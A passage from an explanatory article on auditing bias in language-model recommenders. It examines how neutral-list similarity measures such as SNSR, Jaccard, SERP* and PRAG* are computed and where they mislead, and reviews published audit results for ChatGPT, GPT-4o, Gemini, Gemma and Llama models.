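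In the lists of the group with nine shared songs, those songs hold ranks 1 to 9. By the printed formula they earn 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 points out of 55, for a score of 0.98. The library's answer is 0.28636, which is 63/220. The divisor, 220, is four times 55. The 63 is the sum 11 + 10 + … + 3, in which each shared song has earned one point too many. The other group's score, 0.27045, fits the same pattern. The library is therefore calculating this:

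Σ 1[v ∈ R] × (K − rₐ(v) + 2) / [2K(K + 1)]

A program would do exactly this if it counted ranks from 0 instead of 1 and multiplied by a half where the formula calls for 2.

With K = 20, the library's version gives two identical lists a score of 230/840, or 0.274. Lists that share 18 titles score between 0.225 and 0.268, depending on the positions of the two unshared titles, and the published 0.2546 falls within that range. For race in the film results, the lowest Jaccard similarity is 0.325, which means about ten shared titles, and the lowest SERP* score is 0.126. That score also fits the library's version, which gives lists with ten shared titles between 0.08 and 0.20, but not the printed formula, which gives them at least 0.26.

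Zhang and colleagues very probably used the same constant. This is an inference from another team's program and the fit of the numbers, not from their notebook, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both ends of the scale.

The error has a limited effect within the paper. It shrinks every group's SERP* score in much the same way, so a group that was far from the neutral list still looks far from it. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the attributes by PRAG*, which the error does not affect. But the error understates the gaps between groups. For religion in music, the published SNSR is 0.019 by SERP* and 0.071 by PRAG*, so a reader might conclude that the difference between religious groups nearly disappears once the top of the list gets more weight. The printed SERP* formula would give about 0.07 instead of 0.019.

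### The same names on different scales

The manuscript of the FaiRLLM paper gives the divisor for PRAG* as K(K + 1), but the final version gives K(K − 1)/2. A list of K titles contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so identical lists score 1 only with the final version's divisor. With the other, lists of 20 could score at most 190/420, or 0.45. Zhang and colleagues report PRAG* scores of up to 0.88, so they cannot have used the manuscript's divisor.

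Deldjoo and Di Noia print K(K + 1) as the divisor for PRAG*, and their requests ask for ten titles. By their formula, two identical lists of ten would score 45/110, or 0.41. Bouchard prints the same divisor but also states that all the recommendation measures range from 0 to 1. The LangFair library does divide by K(K + 1) in practice. In the songs example, both groups have a PRAG* score of 0.38, which is close to the library's maximum of 0.41 but would be a poor match on Zhang and colleagues' scale.

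Andre and colleagues also print K(K + 1) as the divisor, but they can't have used it to get their results. They report 1 minus the similarity, which would be at least 0.55 with that divisor and lists of 20. Their averages for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, range from 0.20 to 0.50.

The formula printed in a paper in this field is therefore a poor guide to how its results were calculated. A better check is to run the code on two identical lists and see whether it returns 1, which takes a minute.

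The abbreviations also mean different things in different papers. *FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025), which presents a method for reducing bias in recommendations from language models, expands SNSV as "Sub-Network Similarity Variance" and SNSR as "Sub-Network Similarity Ratio". It describes SNSV as measuring consistency within a group and SNSR as measuring gaps in meaning between groups. In FaiRLLM, both measure how unevenly the groups resemble the neutral list, so SNSV values from the two papers may not be comparable.

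Papers that use the same formula may apply it to different lists. Deldjoo and Di Noia use the same Jaccard formula as FaiRLLM, which needs no disputed constant, but they describe the user in the third person ("The user is Female"), and their neutral request includes favourite genres and a sample of films the user has rated. That request omits gender and age, but it gives the model far more information about the user than a director's name does. A Jaccard score of 0.6 would therefore mean something different in each audit, because the model had different information and a different number of titles to get right.

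For these reasons, comparing scores across these papers is not a reliable way to rank models or measure progress. Comparisons within one paper are safer, as long as they use the same requests, the same K and the same code.

### A level or a range

The bias score that Andre and colleagues report for each label, B(a) = 1 − Sim(a), is the distance between one group's list and the neutral list. SNSR is the range of those distances, the largest minus the smallest. Two invented models show how far the two measures can disagree.

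| | Similarity, "woman" | Similarity, "man" | B, "woman" | B, "man" | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When the user mentions a gender, Model X rewrites most of the list, about equally for men and women. Model Y changes little of the list, but it changes more for women. Y is much less biased when measured by the level, but X is when measured by the range. The level is more relevant to someone who thinks gender should make no difference to film recommendations, and the range to someone who worries that the default suits men better than women. However, a small range does not mean that men and women are getting the same films.

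Malfunctions also affect the level and the range differently. Llama 3.2 3B sometimes repeated a song several times in one list. Andre and colleagues thought this had probably inflated its bias scores, and used the steadier Gemma models for most of their tests. A fault like that raises the level for every label, even if the model treats no group worse, but it raises the range only if it affects some groups more than others.

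A wrong constant matters much more for a level than for a range. Adding the same amount to every group's similarity leaves the range unchanged. Dividing every similarity by four shrinks the range, but zero still means that the groups are equal. Either error distorts a level, because the formula subtracts the similarity from 1 and assumes that identical lists score 1.

Andre and colleagues adopted FaiRLLM's three measures, and their SERP* results are odd in the same way as the originals. For Gemma 3 4B and music, the average bias is 0.27 by Jaccard, 0.20 by PRAG* and 0.77 by SERP*. A Jaccard bias of 0.27 means that the lists share about 17 titles in 20. For such lists, the printed SERP* formula would give a bias of at most 0.27, even if all the changes were at the top. With LangFair's constant, the lowest possible bias is 1 − 0.274, or about 0.73, and all six SERP* averages in the comparison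 of Gemma and Llama lie between 0.76 and 0.83. If their code used that constant, a model that gave everybody the same twenty songs, whatever the label, would still have a bias score of about 0.73.

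## What have neutral-list audits found?

Neutral-list audits have consistently found that labels change a language model's recommendations, some more than others. The size of the effect varies widely with the model, the label and the kind of item. The comparisons below mostly use Jaccard similarity.

### ChatGPT in 2023

When Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on music, similarity to the neutral list differed most by religion, averaging 0.650 for the religious group furthest from the list and 0.706 for the closest. In lists of 20 songs, that is about 15.8 and 16.5 shared songs, a difference of less than one song. Similarity differed least by physique, where the two figures were 0.797 and 0.801.

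Labels changed the film lists much more than the music lists. For race, similarity ranged from 0.325 to 0.491, or about 10 to 13 shared films out of 20. For country, it ranged from 0.380 to 0.573, or about 11 to 15 shared films. The favourite artist named in each request may explain part of the difference. A famous singer's songs can fill a list of 20, but few directors have made 20 films, so the label can affect more of the list.

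In the film results, every religion changed the list more than either gender did. The religious group closest to the neutral list had a similarity of only 0.406, while the further of the two genders had 0.459. Similarity varied more by gender, though, with a range of 0.087 compared with 0.065 for religion, so gender looks like the bigger problem if judged by range alone.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was unfair on most of the attributes. They wrote that the groups whose lists were furthest from the neutral list mostly matched existing social attitudes, and gave "African" as their example. Distance from the neutral list doesn't show that African users got worse films, but *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) cites their work as evidence that ChatGPT's film suggestions for African users were "systematically worse".

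Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were robust by cutting the lists to shorter lengths. The gaps persisted, and the groups mostly stayed in the same order, so the gaps don't come only from the bottom of the lists. But the shorter lists are just the tops of the originals, so this check isn't a second experiment.

The misspelled continent labels "Afrian" and "Africcan" produced lists further from the neutral one than misspellings of "American" did, so ChatGPT evidently recognised the intended words. When the requests were in Chinese, the lists for "African" and "Asian" were again further from the neutral list than the one for "American", although one might have expected Chinese to bring the neutral list closer to the Asian one.

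### Users known only by a label

If the favourite singer were the whole reason that music changes less than films, the difference should disappear when the request names no favourite. Andre and colleagues gave their models only a label and a catalogue, and for Gemma 3 4B, which Google released in 2025, the difference remained. Their average bias scores, by Jaccard, cover all the labels they tried:

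| | Music | Films | Colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Adding a label changed about three songs out of 20 on average with Gemma, but nearly eight films. The gap between songs and films was smaller for Llama, which tended to repeat songs, and this probably raised its score for music.

Andre and colleagues added colleges because advice about where to study can affect a person's career. Their catalogue came from the 2023 QS World University Rankings. On average, adding a label replaced nearly eight of Gemma's 20 recommended universities. That average includes nationality labels, and a French student may well want to study in France, so the figure is less worrying than it would be for gender alone.

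In a test of Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), bias did not steadily rise or fall with model size. On music and films, the 4-billion-parameter model had the lowest bias scores, and the smallest model had the highest by Jaccard and PRAG*. On colleges, the smallest model did well.

Andre and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest model had trouble ranking items and keeping to the catalogue, while the largest gave labels too much weight, for instance by favouring French items for a French user. If they are right, a model can get a high score by following its instructions badly or by following them closely, so the score is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next. Three models from one family are also weak evidence for any trend, and the team suggests testing models with more than 70 billion parameters.

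Andre and colleagues looked at the content of the lists as well as the overlap. Of the films that Gemma 3 12B recommended to an unlabelled user, 91.3% were Western, by which they mean mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. The share was 94.0% for "an American", 48.0% for "a Chinese" and 22.0% for "a Japanese". It was highest for "an African", at 96.0%, which they consider an anomaly. A similarity score would show that each list differed from the neutral one, but not that the Japanese list was less Western and the African list slightly more Western.

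### Personality in the prompt

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2023 audit to two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It used 1,000 singers, 1,000 directors and lists of 25 titles, and added personality traits to some prompts. The table gives SNSR by Jaccard similarity, alongside the earlier results for ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT, music | ChatGPT, films | GPT-4o, music | GPT-4o, films | Gemini, music | Gemini, films |
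|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.190 | 0.119 | 0.348 | 0.260 |
| Race | 0.017 | 0.166 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Country | 0.048 | 0.193 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| Continent | 0.049 | 0.139 | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.136 | 0.151 |
| Occupation | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.120 |
| Gender | 0.018 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Age | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
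| Physique | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The table shows which attributes mattered most for each model. Religion had the widest range in five of the six columns. Its SNSV was 0.077 for music and 0.057 for films with GPT-4o, and 0.142 and 0.121 with Gemini. For gender, SNSV never exceeded 0.018 in either model. The table doesn't show that models became less fair after 2023, because the two studies used different artists and list lengths.

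The most extreme result was for Gemini's music recommendations across religious groups. The group furthest from the neutral list had a similarity of 0.068, or about 3 shared songs out of 25, and the closest had 0.416, or about 15.

In one example from FairEval, a neutral user who asked for science fiction got films such as *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a user described as a Middle Eastern female professor got *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. Neither of the latter two films is science fiction, so this fault can be detected without a similarity score.

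Some of FairEval's figures can't be right, however. Its PRAG* results for Gemini on films, and its SNSR and SNSV by SERP* for the same test, are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published for ChatGPT on music. All 48 numbers match to four decimal places, even though the model, medium and list length differ. The most likely explanation is a copying error. In the same table, the "lowest" SERP* score for films is higher than the "highest" for six of the eight attributes.

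The Jaccard results are a better guide, but they have problems too. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists the labels for the Gemini test, and "American" appears under both country and continent. In Gemini's film results, every continent has a similarity of 0.215 or less, and every country has a similarity of 0.316 or more. "American" can't fall in both ranges unless some small difference in wording had a large effect. The 2026 paper also repeats FairEval's figures for Gemini, including the copied ones, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

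For personality, FairEval introduces the Personality-Aware Fairness Score, or PAFS. It takes the similarity between the neutral list and the list for each personality, and measures how far these similarities lie from their average:

PAFS = 1 − Σ |Sim(p) − mean| / |P|

Here p is a personality, |P| is the number of personalities, and "mean" is the average of their similarities. If two personalities have similarities of 0.2 and 0.4, each is 0.1 from the average, so PAFS is 0.9. GPT-4o scored above 0.97 and Gemini mostly scored around 0.95 to 0.99. Sah and colleagues treat these scores as a sign of fairness.

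Those scores are less impressive than they look, because PAFS can't fall below 0.5. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5. Like SNSR, PAFS also measures how evenly a model reacts to labels, not how strongly, so a model that replaced the whole list for every personality would get a perfect 1.

In PerFairX, Sah asked ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek for 15 popular titles "suitable for a general audience", then repeated the request with a description of the user's personality. The average similarity between the two lists was 0.25 for films and 0.24 for music with ChatGPT, and 0.18 and 0.19 with DeepSeek. These scores mean that about five or six of the 15 titles appeared in both lists.

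The size of the change in the lists is unsurprising. One of the personality prompts describes "an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories", which includes the user's taste in films as well as their personality, and a good recommender should respond to that taste. Adding this description changes the request much more than inserting "female" before "fan" does, and nobody can separate the effect of the personality from that of the stated taste.

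The evidence on groups is even weaker. PerFairX defines SNSR and SNSV but gives no values for either. It reports demographic parity, the difference between groups in how likely they are to receive a recommendation. When the prompt included personality, that difference rose from 0.679 to 0.825 for ChatGPT's film recommendations and from 0.237 to 0.726 for DeepSeek's. Sah concludes that ChatGPT was slightly fairer between groups, although the disparities in the paper's own table are lower for DeepSeek. The test used only five user profiles for films and five for music, which is too few to compare men with women or old with young.

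### How common the method is, and which models it has reached

The 2023 benchmark is well known, but a survey of fairness in language-model recommenders names few studies that use its scores. Ma and colleagues found 101 candidate papers and kept 77. They name four that report SNSR or SNSV: the original benchmark, FairEval, its 2026 successor and a study of prompts that tell a model to be fair. The true number is higher, because they list only representative studies. The largest category in their classification, with thirteen studies, covers the underlying question of how social attributes affect users.

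Ma and colleagues see experimental control as the method's main strength. The method also detects a model's sensitivity to prompt wording, but they warn that results can depend on the prompt template, the text-generation settings and the choice of similarity measure. They add that many studies report only one run and that the evidence comes mostly from English. Most tests also consist of a single exchange, whereas a person who dislikes a chatbot's suggestions can reply and ask for something else.

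Neutral-list audits of models released in 2026 are hard to find, and papers published that year have mostly tested models from 2023 or 2024. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) studied fairness prompts using Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. It found that SNSR for age was often close to zero in news recommendations because the labelled lists had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones. The large gaps in the table above may or may not exist in current models.

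In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, one of the newest papers to use the method, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) examine whether better training data can make labels matter less. They trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, on the film ratings of 4,995 people, of whom 3,620 were men. Drawing half of the training examples from women made the recommendations less accurate and didn't improve any of the gender measures. Balancing younger and older users worked better, narrowing some of the differences in accuracy between age groups with little downside. Training the model on additional facts about the films reduced SNSR for gender.

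Goksu and colleagues also point out that a poor recommender can look unbiased, because if its lists barely depend on the request, adding a label won't change them much. They therefore checked whether the model's ten recommendations for each user included a film that the user later rated highly. In the best version of their basic set-up, this was true for 12.5% of users. The audits of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Gemini could not include this check because their invented fans had no such ratings.

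### Where the results agree

These audits differed in design, but all found that labels change lists, some more than others. For the three models in the table, religion usually had the widest range and physique the narrowest. The number of labels doesn't explain religion's wide range, because the Gemini test used fewer religions (four) than countries (seven), and the range for religion was still much wider.

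Any list would change somewhat even without a label. When Goksu and colleagues only reworded their requests, the average similarity to the original list was 0.75. But this variation should lower the similarity by roughly the same amount for every group, and the larger audits average over hundreds of requests, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between religious groups in GPT-4o's music lists, where one group had a similarity of 0.50 and another had 0.69. It could easily explain a gap as small as the 0.003 between physiques in ChatGPT's music lists.

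## Can two groups look equal against the neutral list and still get different lists?

Two groups can be equally similar to the neutral list and still get lists with no titles in common. Suppose the neutral list contains titles 1 to 10, group A's list contains titles 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, and group B's list contains titles 6 to 10 and 16 to 20. Each group's list shares five titles with the neutral list, out of 15 distinct titles, so each has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3. SNSR, the range between the groups, and SNSV are therefore both 0, which means the groups are equally similar to the neutral list. The pair overlap, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two groups' lists for the same request, is also 0, but here that means the lists share no titles.

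Taking order into account doesn't reveal the difference. If both lists are in numerical order, each group scores 40/55 on SERP* and 35/45 on PRAG*, so the range is 0 on those measures too.

The example is plausible. A model could fill its unlabelled list half from the men's list and half from the women's. Its SNSR would then be 0, however little the two lists had in common.

The lists for A and B are equally similar to the neutral list, which is the ideal of Zhang and colleagues. For users who don't mention their group, the default therefore favours neither A nor B. But the zero difference in similarity doesn't show that users who do mention their group are treated alike. Sah and colleagues make this mistake when they write that a PAFS score near 1 suggests that a model treats all personality prompts similarly. If A and B were two personalities, PAFS would be exactly 1 even though their lists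 differ.

### What pair overlap can't show

Now suppose that group A's list is titles 1 to 10 and group B's is titles 1 to 5 and 11 to 15. The pair overlap is 1/3. An auditor who looks only at these two lists can't tell what a user who mentions no group will get, and the possibilities are very different:

| Neutral list | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | SNSR | Pair overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
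| 1–10 (same as A) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1–5, 11–15 (same as B) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1–7, 11, 12, 16 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the top row, members of group A lose nothing by leaving out the label, while members of group B lose half of their list. In the next row, the groups are reversed. Only the neutral list distinguishes these cases, so an auditor who cares about the default has to collect it.

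Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, help explain why the two measures give different results. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted most of the fairness metrics they found into three types. Pairwise metrics compare groups two at a time, background metrics compare each group with a reference, and multi-group metrics use all the groups' scores at once. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that the right type depends on the question.

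SNSR combines two of these types. It compares each group with a background, the neutral list, and then takes the range of the resulting scores. Each score depends on how many titles a group shares with the neutral list, but not on which ones, so two groups can get the same score with different titles. Czarnowska and colleagues also warn that combining groups' results into one figure loses information, and they define a version of the background metric that keeps the results separate. Separate results would distinguish the top two rows of the table, which have the same SNSR, but not the groups in the opening example, which both score 1/3.

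### The gap is only a lower bound

SNSR and pair overlap are still related. To see how, turn similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1:

d(A, B) = 1 − J(A, B)

This behaves as a distance should, and in particular it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a direct path between two points is never longer than a path through a third (Bădică and Bădică, 2026, *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*). Mathematicians have proved this for the Jaccard distance many times. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, adds two short algebraic proofs and lists older ones, including one based on random orderings that needs almost no algebra.

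If we shuffle all the titles from the three lists into a random order, we can pick from each list the title that comes first. The picks from two lists match exactly when the first title to appear from either list is in both, and the probability of that is the lists' Jaccard similarity. The distance between two lists is therefore the probability that their picks differ. If the picks from A and B differ, the pick from the neutral list, N, can't match both of them. So the distance between A and B is at most the distance between A and N plus the distance between N and B.

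The same rule holds with the lists in any order, so

d(A, N) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, N)

Moving d(B, N) to the left gives d(A, N) − d(B, N) ≤ d(A, B). The left side equals J(B, N) − J(A, N), because the two 1s cancel. Swapping A and B gives the same limit on the opposite difference, and together the two results give

|J(A, N) − J(B, N)| ≤ 1 − J(A, B)

The gap between two groups' similarities to the neutral list is therefore never larger than the distance between their own lists, but it can be much smaller. In the film example from the start, the gap was 0.42 and the distance between the woman's list and the man's was 0.89. In the numbered example that opens this section, the gap was 0 and the distance was 1. The gap and the distance are equal when A's list is the neutral list.

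Audits report averages over many requests, and the result survives averaging as long as every group's average covers the same requests. The inequality holds for each request, so it also holds for the averages of its two sides. The difference between two averages can't exceed the average size of the individual differences, which gives

|Sim(A) − Sim(B)| ≤ 1 − average pair overlap

Zhang and colleagues combined every label with the same 500 singers or directors, so the bound applies to their Jaccard results. Their largest range in films was 0.193, for country. The two countries at the extremes must therefore have had an average pair overlap of at most 0.807, or about 18 shared films out of 20. This guarantees a difference of only about two films, but the real difference could have been far larger.

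Averaging can also hide differences that appear in individual requests. In an audit with two singers, group A's list might match the neutral list for the first singer while group B's shares nothing with it, and the groups might trade places for the second. Both groups would then have an average similarity of 0.5, so SNSR would be 0, even though the gap was as large as possible for each singer.

The triangle inequality also gives a limit in the other direction, and this one is more reassuring:

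J(A, B) ≥ J(A, N) + J(B, N) − 1

If two groups' lists each have a similarity of 0.9 to the neutral list, their pair overlap is at least 0.8. For physique in music, Zhang and colleagues found similarities of 0.797 and 0.801, so the pair overlap was at least 0.598, which means the lists shared at least about 15 of 20 songs. This minimum depends on how high the similarities are, not on their range. There is no guaranteed overlap when the two similarities add up to 1 or less, as in the opening example.

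None of this applies to SERP*. Suppose two groups receive the same ten titles in opposite orders, and five of those titles are in the neutral list. One group has those five at the top and scores 40/55, while the other has them at the bottom and scores 15/55, so the range is 0.45. But SERP* ignores the order of shared titles, so the two groups' lists have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0 when compared with each other. The range of SERP* scores against the neutral list is therefore not a lower bound on the SERP* distance between the groups.

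### When every group's list moves

The range can also be small when every group's list differs greatly from the neutral list. In Zhang and colleagues' film results, SNSR for religion was only 0.065, but the similarities ran from 0.341 to 0.406, which means that mentioning any religion replaced roughly eight to ten of the 20 films.

The two similarities add up to 0.75, which doesn't guarantee any overlap between the lists those two religious groups received. The average pair overlap could have been anything from 0 to 0.935. The groups may have received nearly the same films or completely different ones, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

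The problem is worst when adding a group label changes nearly the whole list. Similarity can't fall below 0, so the range (SNSR) can't exceed the highest group's similarity. That is why Rotar and colleagues got such low values for age in news recommendations, where SNSR by Jaccard never exceeded 0.011 for any of their combinations of model and prompt. They point out that SNSR and SNSV don't take the average similarity into account.

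One problem was that their models wrote news headlines freely, so two differently worded headlines about the same subject counted as different items. BERTScore, which compares meaning, gave higher similarities, but SNSR for age in news still stayed below 0.1.

The same caution applies to improvements. Rotar and colleagues report that a prompt telling Llama 3.1 to reflect on possible biases reduced SNSV for age in job recommendations by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. The age groups' similarities to the neutral list became more even, but they may not have become higher, and a college student and a senior citizen may still see different jobs.

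Newer models show the same pattern. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark that weights fairness tests by how much harm a biased answer could do, includes a test of recommendations. It compares labelled lists with neutral ones and reports the similarity for each group. These are its results by ethnicity for one of its two kinds of request, with the range added:

| | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
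| Arab | 0.487 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
| Asian | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.235 |
| Western | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.230 |
| Range | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.005 |

By range, o4-mini is the fairest of the three, but by level, which *HALF* uses, it is clearly the least fair. The same contrast appears for gender. The gap between men and women was 0.011 for o4-mini and 0.062 for Claude 4, but Claude 4's lists for both genders were about twice as similar to its neutral lists as o4-mini's were to its own.

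A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an even smaller range, 0.003, with similarities between 0.042 and 0.045 for the three ethnic groups. This was the best score for evenness, even though the model's labelled lists were almost unrelated to its neutral lists. Refusals can't be the main cause of the low similarities, although *HALF* says they are, because nearly all the refusals were for requests that mentioned minors, and the similarity for adults was still only 0.067.

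### Gender and age in one film recommender

Audits rarely report both SNSR and pair overlap for the same system. Goksu and colleagues report both for their Llama 3 film recommender, which was trained on data from the MovieLens website. They gave the model ten films that each user had liked and asked for ten more from a catalogue of 3,883 films. They then repeated the request with a gender or an age group (under 35, or 35 and over) added, keeping the viewing history the same.

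The balanced versions in the table were trained on 99,900 examples, half from each gender or half from each age group. Accuracy is the share of users who were recommended a film they later rated highly. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points, when the request contains no label.

| | Gender | Gender, balanced | Age | Age, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
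| Accuracy | 12.47% | 11.32% | 12.47% | 12.39% |
| Accuracy gap | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Similarity to neutral list | 0.8312 | 0.8240 | 0.8195 | 0.8305 |
| SNSR | 0.0519 | 0.0636 | 0.0017 | 0.0077 |
| Pair overlap | 0.8110 | 0.7918 | 0.8407 | 0.8471 |

Before balancing, SNSR was 30 times as high for gender as for age, so an auditor relying on it would worry about gender and ignore age. But gender changed the lists only somewhat more than age did. Pair overlap was 0.811 between the lists for "male" and "female" and 0.841 between those for the two age groups. In both cases, the two lists shared about nine films in ten.

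The age lists were also more similar to each other than to the neutral list, whereas the gender lists were less similar to each other than to the neutral list. Some of the effect of an age label therefore seems to come from mentioning age at all, whichever age it is. A shift of that kind moves both groups away from the neutral list together and leaves SNSR close to 0. (All of these overlaps are higher than the 0.75 that merely rewording the request produced in an earlier version of the model.)

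The triangle bound doesn't apply here, although the numbers satisfy it (0.0519 is less than 1 − 0.811), because it requires both averages to cover the same requests. Goksu and colleagues define each group's average similarity over the users in that group, so the averages for men and women come from different viewing histories. For pair overlap, they compared lists from the same history under both labels.

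As an extreme case, suppose that a model given any one viewing history returns the same list for "male" as for "female". Adding either label changes nothing when the history belongs to a man but replaces the whole list when it belongs to a woman. The pair overlap is 1, because the choice of label never matters, yet SNSR is also 1. The published SNSR for gender may therefore reflect a difference between men's and women's histories as well as a difference between the two words. Goksu and colleagues needed lists under both labels to calculate pair overlap, so they could separate the two effects without sending another request, by averaging each label's similarity to the neutral list over all 4,995 users.

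Balancing the training data by age raised SNSR from 0.0017 to 0.0077, which counts as less fair. It also raised pair overlap from 0.841 to 0.847, which counts as more fair, and narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups. An engineer who selected models by SNSR would have rejected the balanced version, even though it was better on every other fairness measure in the table and lost almost no accuracy.

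These changes are small, though, and Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once. Retraining a version might change SNSR or pair overlap by as much as balancing did. The result is good evidence that the measures can disagree in practice, but weak evidence about whether balancing by age helps.

Balancing by gender made every measure worse, possibly because the data included only 1,375 women. To supply half of the examples, each woman had to contribute about 36, compared with about 14 for each man, so the model learned from fewer people's tastes. Balancing by age required much more even contributions, with about 23 examples from each older user and 18 from each younger one.

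Adding facts about the films to the training data nearly halved SNSR for gender, from 0.0519 to 0.0291, while the average similarity to the neutral list fell slightly, from 0.831 to 0.827. So the labels changed the lists about as much as before, but more evenly. Goksu and colleagues don't report pair overlap for this version, so it isn't clear whether the men's and women's lists became more alike. For age, SNSR rose from 0.0017 to 0.0123.

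### When the neutral list makes no difference

Sometimes the choice of neutral list doesn't affect the comparison between groups at all. This happens when the auditor first gives each list a score of its own, such as the share of action films in it, and then subtracts the neutral list's score from each group's. Call the average scores b(A), b(B) and b(N). If all three averages cover the same users, then

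[b(A) − b(N)] − [b(B) − b(N)] = b(A) − b(B)

In Andre and colleagues' results, the share of action films is 35.0% by default, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". The boy's share is 5.5 points above the default and the girl's is 20.2 points below it, a difference of 25.7 points between them. Subtracting 14.8% from 40.5% gives the same answer, so the difference would still be 25.7 points if the default were 20% or 90%. Similarly, dividing both groups' scores by the neutral score leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

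The neutral figure therefore adds nothing to the estimate of the gap between boys and girls, so an auditor who wants only that gap can skip the requests for the neutral list.

The neutral figure cancels out only if the auditor records whether each group is above or below it. If the auditor records only the size of each departure, a default of 27.65%, halfway between the two groups, would make both departures 12.85 points and the range between them 0, although the groups would still be 25.7 points apart. Jaccard similarity also measures how far a list is from the neutral list but not in which direction, so the neutral list does not cancel out of SNSR.

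The neutral score also stays in the calculation when the groups consist of different people. Suppose a system without labels finds a film the user likes for 50% of men and 40% of women, and with labels the figures are 52% and 45%. The labels help women more, by 5 points compared with 2 for men, but the labelled results still favour men by 7 points. Without the neutral results, an auditor couldn't see that the labels had narrowed the gap from 10 points.

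In *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, Deldjoo and Nazary (2024) propose measures of both kinds, based on how well a list serves the user. One compares men's gain from the correct label with women's gain, so the neutral score affects the result. For the other, the auditor treats every user as male, then every user as female, and subtracts the neutral score from the average each time. They discuss which reference to use for this measure and choose the neutral list. But by their definition, both averages cover all the users, so the choice of reference can't affect the difference between them.

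The published figures for age don't seem to follow that definition. Allowing for rounding, every change for one age group is a multiple of 1/21, and every change for the other is a multiple of 1/219. If each person's score moves in steps of one third, those fractions fit groups of 7 and 73 people, which add up to the 80 users in the study. If the groups were those sizes, the averages cover different people and the neutral score does not cancel. The one statistically significant result in the table, a difference of 0.055 between the age groups, would also depend on a group of only seven people.

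## Is the neutral list neutral?

A neutral request leaves out the user's group, but any answer suits some people better than others. A student who asks a chatbot where to apply, without mentioning her race, still gets a list of five universities. The objection to neutral-list audits is that this list suits some assumed student, so an auditor who measures how far each group's list is from the neutral one is measuring how far it is from that student's list.

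An unlabelled list can lean towards one group's tastes because the model defaults to them when it has no information about the user. It can also lean that way because the request still contains a clue to the user's group after the auditor has removed the label. An auditor can address only the second cause, by rewriting the request, because they can't change the model.

### Clues that stay in the request

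FaiRLLM's neutral request names a favourite singer or director, and some singers have many more female fans than male ones. If ChatGPT has learned that association, its neutral list for such a singer will already resemble its list for a woman, so adding "female" will change little. Likewise, adding "male" will change little for a singer with mostly male fans. Averaged over 500 singers, these opposite biases could cancel out and leave an SNSR near 0, even though hardly any single list was neutral.

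A viewing history reveals more about a user than one singer's name does. Deldjoo and Di Noia's neutral requests describe the films a user has enjoyed. They themselves argue that a company couldn't make its recommender fair just by deleting words such as "woman" from requests, because people's preferences can still reveal their gender.

The way people write is also a clue to who they are. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests whether such clues alter medical and legal answers. It compares each group with a chosen reference group, such as women with men, instead of with an unlabelled user. This is sensible because even an unlabelled user writes in some style.

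A model's default can depend on whether the user types or talks. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most models gave adult-like answers to text requests that specified no style. Spoken requests, which also carry the user's voice, shifted the answers toward those suited to a child, but the shift did not reliably track the speaker's age.

### Advice on universities and neighbourhoods

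Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied advice that matters more than film recommendations. They generated requests in which imaginary school-leavers asked for five American universities and imaginary graduates asked for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The requests included details such as exam scores, budgets and means of transport, because without them the models kept recommending the same generic places.

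Seven models each received 8,600 requests per task, about 120,000 requests in all. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The published results use answers collected in February 2025.

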